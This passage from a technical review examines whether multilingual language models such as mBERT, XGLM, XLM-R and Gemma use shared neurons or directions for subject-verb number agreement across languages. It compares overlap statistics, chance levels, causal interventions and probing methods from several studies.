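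The split-half test would expose this problem, because two lists from French alone would also share only about 5%. Exchanging values along the whole direction would change the verb in both languages. Something like this may happen in real models, since Mueller and colleagues found that XGLM seems to distribute number over most of its neurons when other words separate the subject and verb.

The reverse can also happen: complete overlap with a signal that doesn't carry over. Here a single neuron determines the verb's number in both languages. A positive activation promotes the French plural *parlent* and the German singular *spricht*, and a negative one promotes *parle* and *sprechen*. The table shows what happens when an experimenter gives the neuron its value from a French plural sentence, +1:

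| Sentence | Neuron's own value | Original verb | Verb with the French plural value |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, singular subject | −1 | parle | parlent |
| German, singular subject | +1 | spricht | spricht |
| German, plural subject | −1 | sprechen | spricht |

The French "plural" signal produces a singular German verb, whether the verb was singular or plural before. The neuron is still at the top of both lists, and its NIE is positive in both languages because each language's NIE is calculated with values from that language. Boguraev and colleagues' method would also miss the reversal, since it takes only the direction from French and uses values along it from German sentences. Adding a fixed plural signal, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did, would reveal the reversal.

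They also found a hint of such a reversal in Gemma 2B. One MLP neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative, for all the English and Spanish verbs they tested. But negative activations also promote a few less common plural forms, such as Spanish *continúan* ("they continue") and Italian *sembrano* ("they seem").

### Why percentages from different studies are not comparable

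Four studies report the overlap between top-k lists of layer-output neurons. One of them is by Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, who compared 43 languages. An overlap of 20% would mean something different in each:

| Study | N | k | Chance overlap | 20% relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues, mBERT | 9,984 | 30 | 0.3% | 67 times |
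| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | all layers | top 1% | 1% | 20 times |
| Stańczak and colleagues, mBERT | 768 | 50 | 6.5% | 3.1 times |
| de Varda and Marelli | 768 | 100 | 13% | 1.5 times |

Dividing by chance doesn't make the results comparable, because the highest possible enrichment is N/k, which is 333 in the first row and 7.7 in the last. The studies also rank neurons differently. Mueller and colleagues use a neuron's effect on the verb, and Stańczak and colleagues use its value to a probe. De Varda and Marelli use probe weights and differences in average activation, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues use the difference in activation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

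Studies define overlap in different ways. Some use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared units by the number of distinct units on the two lists together. If two lists of 50 have 10 units in common, each shares 20% of its units with the other, but their Jaccard index is 10/90, or 11%. The result also depends on the kind of unit compared. In Hanna and colleagues' study, every pair of tasks had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 for heads and feed-forward blocks, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for the connections between these components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices researchers make when searching for circuits, including the ablation method, the size of the circuit and the wording of the prompts.

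Comparisons within one study are safer. Suppose French shares more units with Spanish than with Finnish in the same model, with the same k and equivalent sentences. Different chance levels can't explain that difference, but a noisier ranking for Finnish could.

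## Do the same neurons carry agreement in English, French, German and Dutch?

Mostly different neurons carry agreement in the four languages, according to the first causal test across languages, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2022. They ranked the layer-output neurons of two multilingual models by their effect on the verb (the NIE), separately for each language, and compared the top 30. The English list shared more neurons with the French, German and Dutch lists than expected by chance in XGLM, an autoregressive model, but usually not in mBERT, a masked model. In both models, most neurons on the English list were absent from each of the other lists.

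### Models and sentences

The study used a small version of XGLM with 564 million parameters. This version has 25,600 layer-output neurons for each token position (25 vectors of 1,024 coordinates), compared with 9,984 in mBERT. The study also covered models trained on a single language: BERT and GPT-2 for English, CamemBERT for French, GermanBERT for German, BERTje for Dutch and FinnishBERT for Finnish.

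The sentences are translations of the English ones that Finlayson and colleagues had used:

| Language | Subject | Prepositional phrase | Relative clause | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The woman | behind the cars | that the guards like | observes |
| French | L'homme (the man) | devant le chat (in front of the cat) | que le chef suit (that the boss follows) | approuve (approves) |
| German | Der Arzt (the doctor) | nahe den Äpfeln (near the apples) | den die Tiere vergeben (that the animals forgive) | weiß (knows) |
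| Dutch | De schrijver (the writer) | achter de fiets (behind the bike) | die de ouder roept (that the parent calls) | begrijpt (understands) |
| Finnish | Täti (the aunt) | puiden lähellä (near the trees) | jota luistelijat kehuvat (that the skaters praise) | ymmärtää (understands) |

The subject and verb were either adjacent or separated by a phrase or a clause. The noun in the phrase or clause could be singular or plural, so there were five conditions in each language. Each structure had up to 200 sentences, and the subject and both verb forms had to be single tokens.

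These sentences make the languages look more alike than they are in ordinary text. The English, French, German and Dutch versions match word for word. German and Dutch often put the verb at the end of a clause, after its object, but here the only object is the relative pronoun, which comes first in all five languages. The Finnish version differs mainly because it has no articles and puts "near" after "trees".

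Case marking varies between the languages. The endings of the German *den Äpfeln* and the Finnish *puiden* show that these nouns aren't the subject, whereas the English "the cars" could be a subject. The German relative clause also lacks the required commas and uses *den* where *vergeben* in the sense of "forgive" takes *dem*. The wrong pronoun probably matters little for agreement, because both forms show that the doctor isn't the one forgiving, but the German sentences are less natural than the English originals.

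The published comparisons of neurons pair English with French, German and Dutch, but don't pair any of those three with each other. We therefore can't tell from them whether German and Dutch, which are closely related, share more neurons with each other than either does with English. Finnish appears in the analysis of layers but not in these comparisons, and Mueller, Xia and Linzen did not test Russian.

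### The same layers in every language

To find where agreement happens in a model, Mueller and colleagues repeated the layer analysis that Finlayson and colleagues had done for English. As in GPT-2, every model had two patterns in every language, one for verbs right after their subject and one for verbs further away.

The masked models also have two patterns, which makes this contrast more convincing. In GPT-2, an adjacent subject is the last word before the prediction, so part of the difference could come from the position of the swap. A masked model predicts the verb at the verb's own position, which the subject never occupies, so the position of the swap can't explain its two patterns.

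A single mechanism could still produce both patterns. Mueller, Xia and Linzen mention research on factual knowledge in which some parts of a model stored a fact and others expressed it. Similarly, one part of the agreement mechanism could identify the subject's number and another could produce the verb form, and only the second might depend on distance.

In a multilingual model, agreement involved much the same layers whatever the language. The single-language models BERT (English), CamemBERT (French) and GermanBERT (German) handled it in different layers, although the three languages are fairly similar.

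Some of the variation between the single-language models may come from differences in training, so comparing them with mBERT doesn't establish that training on many languages at once pushes the languages towards a common solution. Different teams trained CamemBERT and GermanBERT on different texts, starting from different random weights, whereas English and French in mBERT pass through the same weights. Finlayson and colleagues found that even two English models can differ in this way, since XLNet did not have GPT-2's two patterns. The five sizes of GPT-2 did have similar patterns.

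Earlier research had found agreement easier to learn in languages with clear grammatical cues such as case endings. Mueller and colleagues also considered whether case endings lead a model to compute agreement differently. If so, German and Finnish should have stood out, but they did not. In mBERT, Finnish had a similar pattern across layers to the other four languages, although it belongs to a different language family.

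This pattern is only weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because it shows how deep in the model the effect occurs, not how the model produces it. Two attention heads in layer 8 would produce similar patterns even if one relied on case endings in Finnish and the other on word order in English. Mueller, Xia and Linzen point out that using the same layers does not imply using the same neurons.

### How many of the top 30 neurons are shared?

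For the comparison of neurons, each condition in each language has one top-30 list covering all layers. With five conditions in English and five in French, there are 25 pairs of lists to compare. The probability of about 8.6% that two random mBERT lists share at least one neuron comes from

1 − (9954/9984 × 9953/9983 × … × 9925/9955) ≈ 0.086.

Each fraction is the probability that the next French neuron is also missing from the English list. About two in 25 pairs of random lists would share a neuron. For XGLM's 25,600 neurons, the same calculation gives a probability of only 0.035 that two random lists share a neuron.

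In XGLM, English shared significantly more neurons with each of the other languages than chance could explain, for all the structures. In mBERT, the overlap was significant only when both lists came from sentences with words between the subject and verb, and those words were a prepositional phrase for at least one of the lists. Overlap was highest between English and French. But even in XGLM, the overlap between languages was far lower than the overlap between two structures in the same language, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that most agreement neurons are specific to one language.

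"Significant overlap" and "mostly language-specific" may sound contradictory, but significance requires very few shared neurons. The table shows how many of the 30 two languages must share for the probability of a result at least that high to be below 5%:

| Model | Top neurons could be anywhere in the model | All top neurons are in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 2 | 4 |
| XGLM | 1 | 4 |

A significance test can show that two languages share more neurons than expected by chance, but the percentage shared is needed to measure how much they overlap. If the neurons could come from anywhere in XGLM, a single shared neuron would be significant, even though the other 29 were different. If English and French shared six, that would be about 170 times the average for random lists, but 80% of the English neurons would still be missing from the French list.

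The second column matters because multilingual models use similar layers in every language, so the top neurons for English and French are likely to come from the same part of the model. The right threshold lies between the two columns, depending on how concentrated the neurons are. An overlap of one or two neurons in XGLM would therefore be weak evidence of sharing, but six would be strong evidence under either assumption.

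Significant overlap in all 25 comparisons for a language pair is more persuasive than significant overlap in one, but the 25 tests aren't independent. For English and French, each English list appears in five comparisons. If one neuron ranks near the top in every English and every French condition, it adds to the overlap in all 25.

### Are the shared neurons tied to a sentence structure?

In XGLM, two languages generally had no more neurons in common for the same structure than for different ones. For example, the English list for relative clauses overlapped no more with the French list for relative clauses than with the French list for simple sentences. If the model had a shared mechanism for agreement across relative clauses, the two relative-clause lists should have overlapped more.

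The pattern within English is different. Finlayson and colleagues predicted how similar each pair of structures should be from features such as the distance between subject and verb and whether a relative clause separates them. They then compared these predictions with the overlap between the top 5% of neurons in a layer for each structure. The match was best in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, where similar structures shared more neurons, much as predicted. Transformer-XL generally had more overlap, while XLNet had less overlap and a noisier pattern.

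Mueller and colleagues suggest that XGLM's shared neurons are general agreement neurons, not specific to one language or structure. These neurons might, for example, represent the subject's number, which the model needs for every sentence in the study. If so, the model could still use different neurons to handle relative clauses in English and French. Kryvosheieva and colleagues similarly found that different types of agreement use some of the same units in newer models.

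Another possible, less interesting explanation is that the sentences for different structures reuse the same words. In the examples above, "the woman" and "observes" appear in all the English conditions, and *l'homme* and *approuve* in all the French ones. A neuron that responds to something about these words could therefore be on the list for every structure.

### Word pairs and plausible meanings

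Changing "woman" to "women" may affect the next verb for reasons other than agreement. Perhaps "woman observes" is a more common word sequence than "woman observe", or certain actions make more sense for one person than for several. A neuron that responded to either of these could have a high NIE without representing grammatical number.

To test this, Mueller and colleagues created two English baselines, one for pairs of words that often occur together and one for how plausible a sentence's meaning is, and ranked the neurons by NIE on each. In both mBERT and XGLM, the top neurons for the baselines had no or almost no overlap with the top neurons for agreement. The overlap between different agreement structures was much higher and was significant.

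This test covered only English, but word pairs and plausibility probably don't explain the neurons that English shares with French either. Those neurons are all on the English lists, and almost none of the neurons on those lists are top neurons for word pairs or plausibility. The two explanations might still account for some of the neurons that are important only in French or German.

Both the multilingual and English studies included a control model with random weights. The random mBERT's lists had almost no overlap. The random GPT-2 had its largest effects at the initial word vectors, but these were too small to mean much, and effects in the later layers stayed close to zero. These controls show that the trained models learned to process agreement with particular neurons, but not whether those neurons represent number in general or the number of certain words.

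### How much of the overlap comes from vocabulary?

A neuron's effect can depend on the words in the sentence. Each word form has its own initial vector, and the difference between the vectors for "manager" and "managers" reflects grammatical number, how common the two words are, and the contexts in which people use them. The verb matters too, since a neuron might help the model choose between "observe" and "observes" but not between "see" and "sees".

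Mueller and colleagues therefore replaced long, uncommon words such as "managers" and "observe" with short, common ones such as "cats" and "see". In the single-language BERT models, the effects in each layer were almost the same as before, except in layer 11 of CamemBERT, where they were far larger than in any other layer.

The individual neurons changed more than the layers did. In both multilingual models, especially XGLM, the lists for the old and new words still had a fairly high overlap, though somewhat lower than that between lists from sentences with the same words. If the neurons represented only agreement, the lists for the same structure should have been nearly identical whatever the words. Mueller, Xia and Linzen acknowledge that vocabulary may account for a notable part of the overlap in their main results. Alternatively, they say, the neurons may respond to both grammar and vocabulary.

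This affects how we should interpret the gap between languages:

| Lists compared | Same language? | Same words? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two English structures | Yes | Yes | High |
| English with long words and with short words | Yes | No | Somewhat lower |
| English and French, German or Dutch | No | No | Much lower; significant throughout XGLM but rarely in mBERT |
| English agreement and the two baselines | Yes | No | Zero or almost zero |

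The second row is a fairer comparison for the third than the first row is, because going from English to French changes the words as well as the language. Comparing the third row with the first can therefore make the languages look more different than they are. In an invented example, two English structures share 15 of their 30 neurons, English sentences with different words share 10, and English and French share 4. New words alone account for 5 of the 11 neurons lost between the first row and the third, which leaves a gap of 6 between English and French.

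Shared words can also make languages look more similar, and may account for some of the neurons that English and French have in common. Many words are alike in the two languages, and some, such as "parents", are spelled the same. A multilingual tokenizer normally gives such a word the same token in both languages, so it has the same initial vector. The ranking includes the layer of initial vectors, which is also one of the two places where effects peaked in the English models when other words separated the subject and verb.

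Mueller and colleagues suggest shared vocabulary and similar word order as possible reasons why English overlaps most with French. Vocabulary is the better explanation for these sentences, because the German and Dutch versions follow English word order as closely as the French ones do. Word order could only matter through what the models learned from other text. English is more closely related to German and Dutch than to French, but it has borrowed much of its vocabulary from French.

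A study could separate these effects by comparing English with French twice, once with similar words ("parents" and *parents*) and once with unrelated ones ("dogs" and *chiens*). If the overlap stayed the same, the shared neurons would be much more likely to represent number in general.

### Words that are a single token

Subjects and verb forms must be single tokens because of how the models work. A masked model fills one hidden position with one token, so there is no principled way to compare a one-token verb with a two-token verb. An autoregressive model's probabilities for successive tokens can be multiplied, but the product tends to be higher for shorter sequences, which would bias the comparison.

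This rules out many words, especially in multilingual models, whose tokenizers split a greater proportion of words into pieces. The remaining verbs have a separate token for each form, such as "see" and "sees". When the tokenizer splits a verb into a stem and an ending, the model predicts the stem first and then has to choose the ending. Mueller and colleagues say that models may use a different mechanism to choose the ending, one that their method can't detect.

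Languages might share more of the mechanism for choosing an ending, because the model makes the same kind of choice with many different stems, or they might share less, because their endings differ. The overlaps apply to common verbs that the model treats as whole words.

### One neuron at a time

The method also changes only one neuron at a time, but a model probably represents agreement with sets of neurons. Neurons that can replace one another may therefore be missing from the top 30, and Mueller and colleagues say it isn't clear how this redundancy affected the overlaps they found.

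Thirty neurons are also only 0.3% of the neurons in mBERT and 0.12% of those in XGLM. In simple English sentences, the combined effect of changing XGLM's top neurons kept growing until about 4,200 had been changed. We can't tell from the overlap among the top 30 whether English and French share the other 4,170 or so. Comparing longer lists would require a split-half test, because weaker effects make the ranking noisier.

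This problem may be worse in larger models. Finlayson and colleagues found that the highest single-neuron effects were smaller in larger versions of GPT-2, and that the peaks were spread over more layers. If multilingual models follow the same trend, a short list of neurons will capture less of the mechanism in larger models, and low overlap between languages' lists will be weaker evidence that the languages use different mechanisms.

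## Why do masked models seem to share less than autoregressive ones?

Masked models may not share less. The evidence for a difference is that the top neurons for English overlapped significantly with those for other languages in XGLM, but usually not in mBERT. These are only two models, and they differ in size, training text and tokenizer as well as training objective. De Varda and Marelli found above-chance overlap in mBERT, and usually more in another masked model, XLM-R, but they measured which neurons contain information about agreement, not which ones affect the verb.

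### Overlap in mBERT and XLM-R

De Varda and Marelli used English, German, French, Hebrew and Russian sentences from tests by Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues. In the short-distance sentences, the verb directly follows its subject ("The author smiles"). In the long-distance sentences, the subject has two verbs and the test concerns the second ("The author knows many different foreign languages and likes to watch television shows"). The ungrammatical versions replace "smiles" with "smile" and "likes" with "like".

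The researchers gave the model the whole sentence, including the verb, with no words masked. They then trained a linear probe to classify the sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical from the activations at the verb. This task differs from predicting the verb, because a neuron that reacts to the mismatch between "author" and "smile" helps the probe but may not help the model choose "smiles" when the verb is hidden. In the long sentences, a neuron could also react to the mismatch between "knows" and "like", because the first verb already shows the subject's number.

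For each model and distance, they chose the layer where the probe was most accurate on average, which was layer 8 or 9 in mBERT and layer 7 in XLM-R. They then ranked that layer's 768 neurons in two ways. One ranking uses the absolute size of the probe's weights. The other needs no probe and ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

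They compared the top 100 neurons in each language. For short-distance agreement in mBERT, the English and French lists based on probe weights share 39 neurons, three times the 13 that two random lists would share on average. An overlap this large would occur by chance less than once in a trillion times, but 61 of the 100 English neurons are not on the French list.

English and French were the most similar pair in that condition. The next table gives the average over all ten language pairs, with the enrichment in brackets, and the number of neurons on all five lists:

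| Model and distance | Two languages, probe weights | All five | Two languages, probe-free | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, short | 24.6 (1.89) | 3 | 33.1 (2.54) | 3 |
| mBERT, long | 28.4 (2.18) | 4 | 42.9 (3.29) | 10 |
| XLM-R, short | 28.6 (2.20) | 6 | 24.2 (1.86) | 4 |
| XLM-R, long | 42.1 (3.23) | 10 | 57.5 (4.42) | 27 |

Three of these averages differ from the published ones. For mBERT at short distance, de Varda and Marelli give an average of 24.9 shared neurons, but the ten overlaps in their table average 24.6. They also give average enrichments of 3.33 instead of 3.23 and 2.74 instead of 2.54. These two are too high because their tables list an enrichment of 3.30 for some overlaps of 30 neurons, but 30 / 13.0 is 2.30.

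Even three neurons on all five lists is far more than expected by chance. Overlap was higher at long distance in both models, even when de Varda and Marelli cut the long-distance data to the size of the short-distance data. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues found significant overlap between languages in mBERT only for sentences with other words between the subject and verb.

De Varda and Marelli also say that XLM-R shares more than mBERT whichever ranking they use, but their figures support this in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which uses the probe-free ranking at short distance, mBERT has the higher overlap.

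Hebrew shared fewer neurons with the other languages. In XLM-R's long-distance lists based on probe weights, it shared 27 on average with each of the others, which shared 52 with one another. In mBERT's short-distance lists, Hebrew and English shared 14, about the number expected by chance. De Varda and Marelli point out that Hebrew is the only one of the five languages that isn't Indo-European. It also inflects many words by changing the vowels between the consonants of a root, so splitting a word into consecutive pieces may not separate the part that marks number.

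Noise may also have reduced the Hebrew overlaps. For short-distance agreement in XLM-R, the probe's accuracy in Hebrew was 17 percentage points below the five-language average, which suggests a less reliable ranking. A split-half test would show how much of the difference comes from noise. German and Russian also had a weak overlap in mBERT, sharing only 17 neurons at short distance, which is not significantly above chance.

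### Can a single neuron detect agreement errors?

For each model and distance, de Varda and Marelli picked the neuron with the highest average probe weight across the five languages. They then tested whether its activation alone could identify agreement errors in a new type of sentence, such as "The surgeons behind the architect smiles". They also tested it in Italian, which had played no part in the selection. Guessing would give 50%:

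| Neuron selected from | Average accuracy in the five languages | Accuracy in Italian |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, short distance | 53% | 57% |
| mBERT, long distance | 59% | 52% |
| XLM-R, short distance | 57% | 60% |
| XLM-R, long distance | 64% | 64% |

The long-distance neurons were significantly better than chance in all five languages, and the one from XLM-R reached 84% in French. The short-distance neuron from mBERT was significantly better than chance only in German and French. In Italian, which wasn't used to find the neurons, all but the long-distance mBERT neuron were significantly better than chance. Random neurons from the same layers scored between 51% and 54% in Italian, so the two XLM-R neurons do seem to respond to agreement there. But Italian is closely related to French, so an unrelated language would have been a harder test.

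De Varda and Marelli also removed each neuron in turn and trained the classifier on the remaining 767. Its accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in every language. They concluded that single neurons are not necessary to compute agreement, but the experiment can't show that, because it removed the neuron only from the classifier's input and left mBERT's own computation unchanged. It does show that information about agreement is redundant, since the classifier can get it from other neurons. mBERT might still depend on the removed neuron when it predicts a verb, and not use the same information in other neurons. Testing this would require changing the neuron inside mBERT and comparing the probabilities of "smile" and "smiles".

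### How concentrated is agreement in each model?

Mueller and colleagues did change neurons inside the models. After ranking the neurons by NIE, they swapped the top group, then the top two groups together, and so on until they had swapped every neuron. A group was 96 neurons in mBERT and 128 in XGLM. The combined effect usually rises to a peak and then falls, and with every neuron swapped it equals the total effect. For adjacent subjects and verbs, the peak came after this share of the neurons:

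| Language | Masked model for that language | mBERT | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| French | 10.6% | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| German | 8.7% | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Dutch | 5.8% | 2.9% | 37.5% |
| Finnish | 4.8% | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that agreement is more concentrated in masked models than in autoregressive ones. GPT-2 fits this pattern, with a peak at 25.0% in English. French is the exception, because mBERT needed a larger share of its neurons than XGLM did. Only four languages were tested in both multilingual models, so even one exception weakens the evidence for the pattern.

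The height of mBERT's peak is more surprising. For adjacent subjects and verbs, the highest NIE was about 340, while the total effect was close to 0. Swapping the most effective set of neurons therefore multiplied the odds of the wrong verb form relative to the right one by about 340, but changing the subject from singular to plural, which swaps all the neurons, barely changed those odds.

Mueller and colleagues think that many other neurons weakly favor the non-agreeing form, perhaps because they track common word pairs or meaning, and together cancel the effect. If so, tests based only on the model's final choice underestimate how much it responds to grammar. In XGLM, the effect also declined after its peak when the subject and verb were adjacent. But when a relative clause with a singular noun separated them, almost every additional group of neurons increased the effect.

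The figure of 340 may be too high, because a few sentences can dominate the average. The researchers also chose the neurons for their large positive effects, so chance can inflate the combined effect unless they measured it on different sentences. Giving about 9% of the neurons plural values while the rest have singular ones also puts the model in a state that no sentence produces.

The small total effect does not seem to explain why mBERT's languages share so few neurons. If the model hardly responds to number in these sentences, its neuron ranking may be mostly noise, and two noisy rankings rarely overlap. But different English sentence structures had significant overlap in mBERT, which noise would not produce.

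The length of the lists doesn't explain the gap either. In English, the peak came after about 860 neurons in mBERT and 4,200 in XGLM, so a list of 30 covers a smaller part of the set in XGLM and should miss more of the shared neurons. Yet XGLM had the higher overlap.

### Do the two studies count the same thing?

Some of the disagreement about mBERT probably comes from how many neurons each study lists and whether it ranks them across the whole model or within one layer. For each language, Mueller and colleagues list the top 30 neurons in the whole model, while de Varda and Marelli list the top 13% of a single layer. A neuron that ranks 80th in its layer in both English and French counts as shared in the second study but can't appear on either list in the first. mBERT could therefore use different neurons for the largest effects in each language but share many of the moderately important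 ones.

The reference population also affects the comparison between mBERT and XGLM. One shared neuron can be enough for significant overlap in XGLM, while at least two are needed in mBERT. XGLM also has more layers, so the same coordinate has more chances to appear on both languages' lists. These differences exaggerate the contrast between the models but may not explain all of it, since the overlap percentages were also generally higher in XGLM.

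The overlap measured in mBERT depends at least as much on how neurons are ranked. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings on the same activations. With their own probe-free ranking, the Spanish and French lists for number in layer 7 shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, against 13 expected by chance. A ranking based on a different kind of probe rarely gave consistent lists across languages.

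Antverg and Belinkov also changed groups of top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Neurons from the probe-free ranking affected the predictions more than neurons from the two probe-based rankings, even though they were less useful to a probe. The neurons that contained information only partly overlapped with those the model used. This suggests how both studies of agreement could be right. mBERT may represent number or agreement errors in neurons that several languages share, but choose the verb form with neurons that are mostly specific to one language. Changing de Varda and Marelli's shared neurons in mBERT would test this.

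XLM-R's higher overlap may also not be entirely specific to agreement. Antverg and Belinkov found that in XLM-R, even lists of neurons for different properties overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, and usually more. Some neurons may appear on many lists because they respond to several properties, or because their activations vary a lot. Comparing the overlap for agreement with the overlap for an unrelated property would show how much is specific to agreement.

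### Training data, size and tokenizer

mBERT and XLM-R have the same number of layers and neurons, and both learn to fill in hidden words. XLM-R had more training text, and it lacks mBERT's second training task, which is to judge whether one sentence follows another. De Varda and Marelli suggest that better-trained models have more language-neutral parts. XGLM also had far more training text than mBERT, so the amount of text may explain some of the gap that Mueller and colleagues attribute to the training objective.

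Stańczak and colleagues found earlier evidence of this kind by probing for grammatical number in general, not agreement. The share of language pairs with significant overlap in neurons was 40% in mBERT, 51% in the base version of XLM-R and 74% in the large version. Languages with more training text tended to share more neurons. Masked models can therefore differ considerably even with the same main training objective.

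The effect of size is less clear. XGLM has 564 million parameters and mBERT has 110 million. Stańczak and colleagues argue that small models have to reuse neurons across languages, while larger models have room for separate neurons, which would predict less sharing in XGLM. Their evidence is that the average percentage of shared neurons is lower in the large version of XLM-R than in the base version. But the large version has 1,024 neurons per layer, so two random lists of 50 would share only 2.4 neurons on average, compared with 3.3 in the base version. For number, the percentage of language pairs with significant overlap was higher in the large version. Boguraev and colleagues found no significant overall effect of size on how well interventions carried over between languages, but they tested only four models, all autoregressive.

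Tokenizers can affect sharing even when everything else stays the same. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter autoregressive models, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. All the tokenizers had 64,000 tokens, but one covered 419 languages and another only the five in the study. The first has fewer tokens for each language, so it splits words into smaller pieces.

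Von Rad and colleagues found that the two languages in a model shared more MLP neurons for factual knowledge with the five-language tokenizer. Their lists of important neurons overlapped more, and more of the damage from ablating one language's neurons carried over to the other. To measure this damage, the researchers ablated the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured how much less probable the correct answer became in the other. They then subtracted the effect of ablating neurons for a different fact, and compared the result with the damage from ablating the second language's own neurons.

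The tokenizer also changed the layer at which the languages aligned. In the 16-layer English–German models, at least 90% of sentences were closest to their own translations from layer 13 onward with the 419-language tokenizer, and from layer 11 onward with the five-language one.

This makes the tokenizer a plausible explanation for the difference between mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and XGLM, which covers 30, though the result for factual knowledge may not apply to agreement. The tokenizer also limited which words the agreement study could use, because subjects and verbs had to be single tokens. The two models may therefore have been tested on different words. Mueller and colleagues left out XLM-R because its tokenizer split too many of their nouns and verbs, so the study has no second multilingual masked model to compare with mBERT.

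### Training objective and text after the verb

Mueller and colleagues suggest that autoregressive models may represent sentence structure differently because they process text from left to right, as people do. An autoregressive model predicts the verb from the words before it, and the subject is usually the best clue among them to the verb's form. A masked model can also use the words after the verb. In "the authors read their books", with "read" hidden, "their" suggests a plural verb. If these later clues vary between languages, a masked model might learn to rely less on a shared mechanism for matching verbs to subjects. This is speculation, and the overlap in XLM-R, which is also a masked model, counts against any simple version of it.

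The words after the verb could also affect the test itself. One of the prompts for mBERT was "The doctor near the cars observes it", with the verb hidden. The word "it" suggests that the hidden word is a verb with an object, a clue that is unavailable to XGLM because it sees only the words before the verb. Running mBERT on the same sentences with and without the words after the verb would show whether they affect the ranking. This test would be easy to run, but it would not remove what the model learned from such words during training.

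Another possibility is that mBERT represents number along a direction spread over many neurons. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that English BERT chose the correct verb form 91% of the time. After an intervention on a linear encoding of the subject's number, it chose the wrong form up to 85% of the time. A masked model can therefore depend on a direction, and comparing individual neurons could miss a direction that languages share. But this would explain the gap only if number were more spread out in mBERT than in XGLM, and the results on concentration mostly suggest the opposite.

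### Which comparison would isolate the objective?

To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would need two multilingual models with the same training text, tokenizer and size, one trained to fill in hidden words and the other to predict the next token. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained such a pair for *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives* and published the weights. Both models have 12 layers with 512 neurons each and learned from texts in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

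Each model has 13 × 512 = 6,656 layer-output neurons, counting the initial vectors, so chance overlap would be the same in both. Five of the languages mark number on verbs, and Chinese could be a control. Researchers could rank neurons by NIE on identical sentences and compare the overlaps. They would need several pairs of models with different starting weights, because Li and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and a difference between two models could be an accident of training.

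This comparison would have to use interventions, because probes on the final layer would put the masked model at a disadvantage. When Li and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech in English, accuracy was 69% for the autoregressive model and 38% for the masked one. When they trained the whole models on the task instead, the masked model was generally better.

No causal study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made this comparison for agreement across languages, although modern multilingual masked models exist. *mmBERT* (2025) reports better classification results than Gemma 3 270M, an autoregressive model of similar size. There are also controlled comparisons of the two training objectives. One of them, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), compares performance on text representation tasks, not internal mechanisms.

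The closest causal study is *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026). Masked diffusion models generate text by repeatedly filling in hidden tokens. The study compared two of them with the autoregressive models they were made from by further training. For each task, it located the connections with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

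When the words before the answer were enough to determine it, the average depth of these connections shifted by less than six layers. In tasks that also depended on later text or on the answer as a whole, it moved 9 to 12 layers earlier. Agreement in "the doctor near the cars observes" is the first kind of task, so masked training may not need to change much about how a model handles it. Kong and colleagues also found that single components were less specialized in the masked versions. This seems to conflict with the more concentrated agreement neurons in mBERT, although the models, tasks and units all differ.

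Kong and colleagues caution that the training data and other conditions changed along with the objective, so they can't attribute the differences to any single factor. A model's first objective may also have lasting effects. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained masked and autoregressive models on the same data, then continued training some of them with the other objective. An autoregressive model with a billion parameters, converted to the masked objective, still did worse on a language-understanding test than a masked model with 400 million. A converted model may therefore keep much of its original way of handling agreement, so a fair test needs models trained with different objectives from the start.

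## Is grammatical number carried by a direction or feature that languages share?

In Google's Gemma models, English and Spanish largely share a direction for grammatical number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a direction in English sentences that also controls whether Spanish verbs are singular or plural. Two languages can share such a direction even if their lists of top neurons barely overlap.

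The evidence for other languages is broader but less direct. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features of number, gender, tense and other categories in 23 languages and found many that several languages share. But they measured how well a classifier detected a category, or how the grammar of a whole translation changed, not which of two verb forms a model chose after a given subject.

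### From subject to verb in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà used prompts with a relative clause between the subject and the verb:

| Language | Prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| English | The executive that embarrassed the manager | has |
| English | The executives that embarrassed the manager | have |
| Spanish | El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante (the engineer who helped the singer) | era (was) |
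| Spanish | Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante (the engineers who helped the singer) | eran (were) |

The researchers got the Spanish nouns and verbs from GPT-4 and dropped any word that Gemma's tokenizer splits into multiple tokens. They chose Gemma because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens contains many whole words from languages other than English.

They patched activations between the two prompts of a pair and measured the change in the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. The number signal took the same route in both languages:

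1. In the early layers, number is at the subject noun. Patching the residual stream there strongly changes the verb.
2. In layer 13 (of 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17), attention brings the number to the last token, "manager" or *cantante*. The most important head is L13H7, which is head 7 of layer 13.
3. Feed-forward blocks at the last token, especially the one in layer 13, then raise the score of one verb form and lower the score of the other.

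Two more heads play similar parts in both languages. L17H4 supports the correct verb form, and L17H7 works against it.

L17H4 attends mainly to the subject noun, but L13H7 attends to much of the prompt. In English, "that" and "embarrassed" pick up the subject's number in the middle layers, so L13H7 may get the number from those words instead of directly from "executives".

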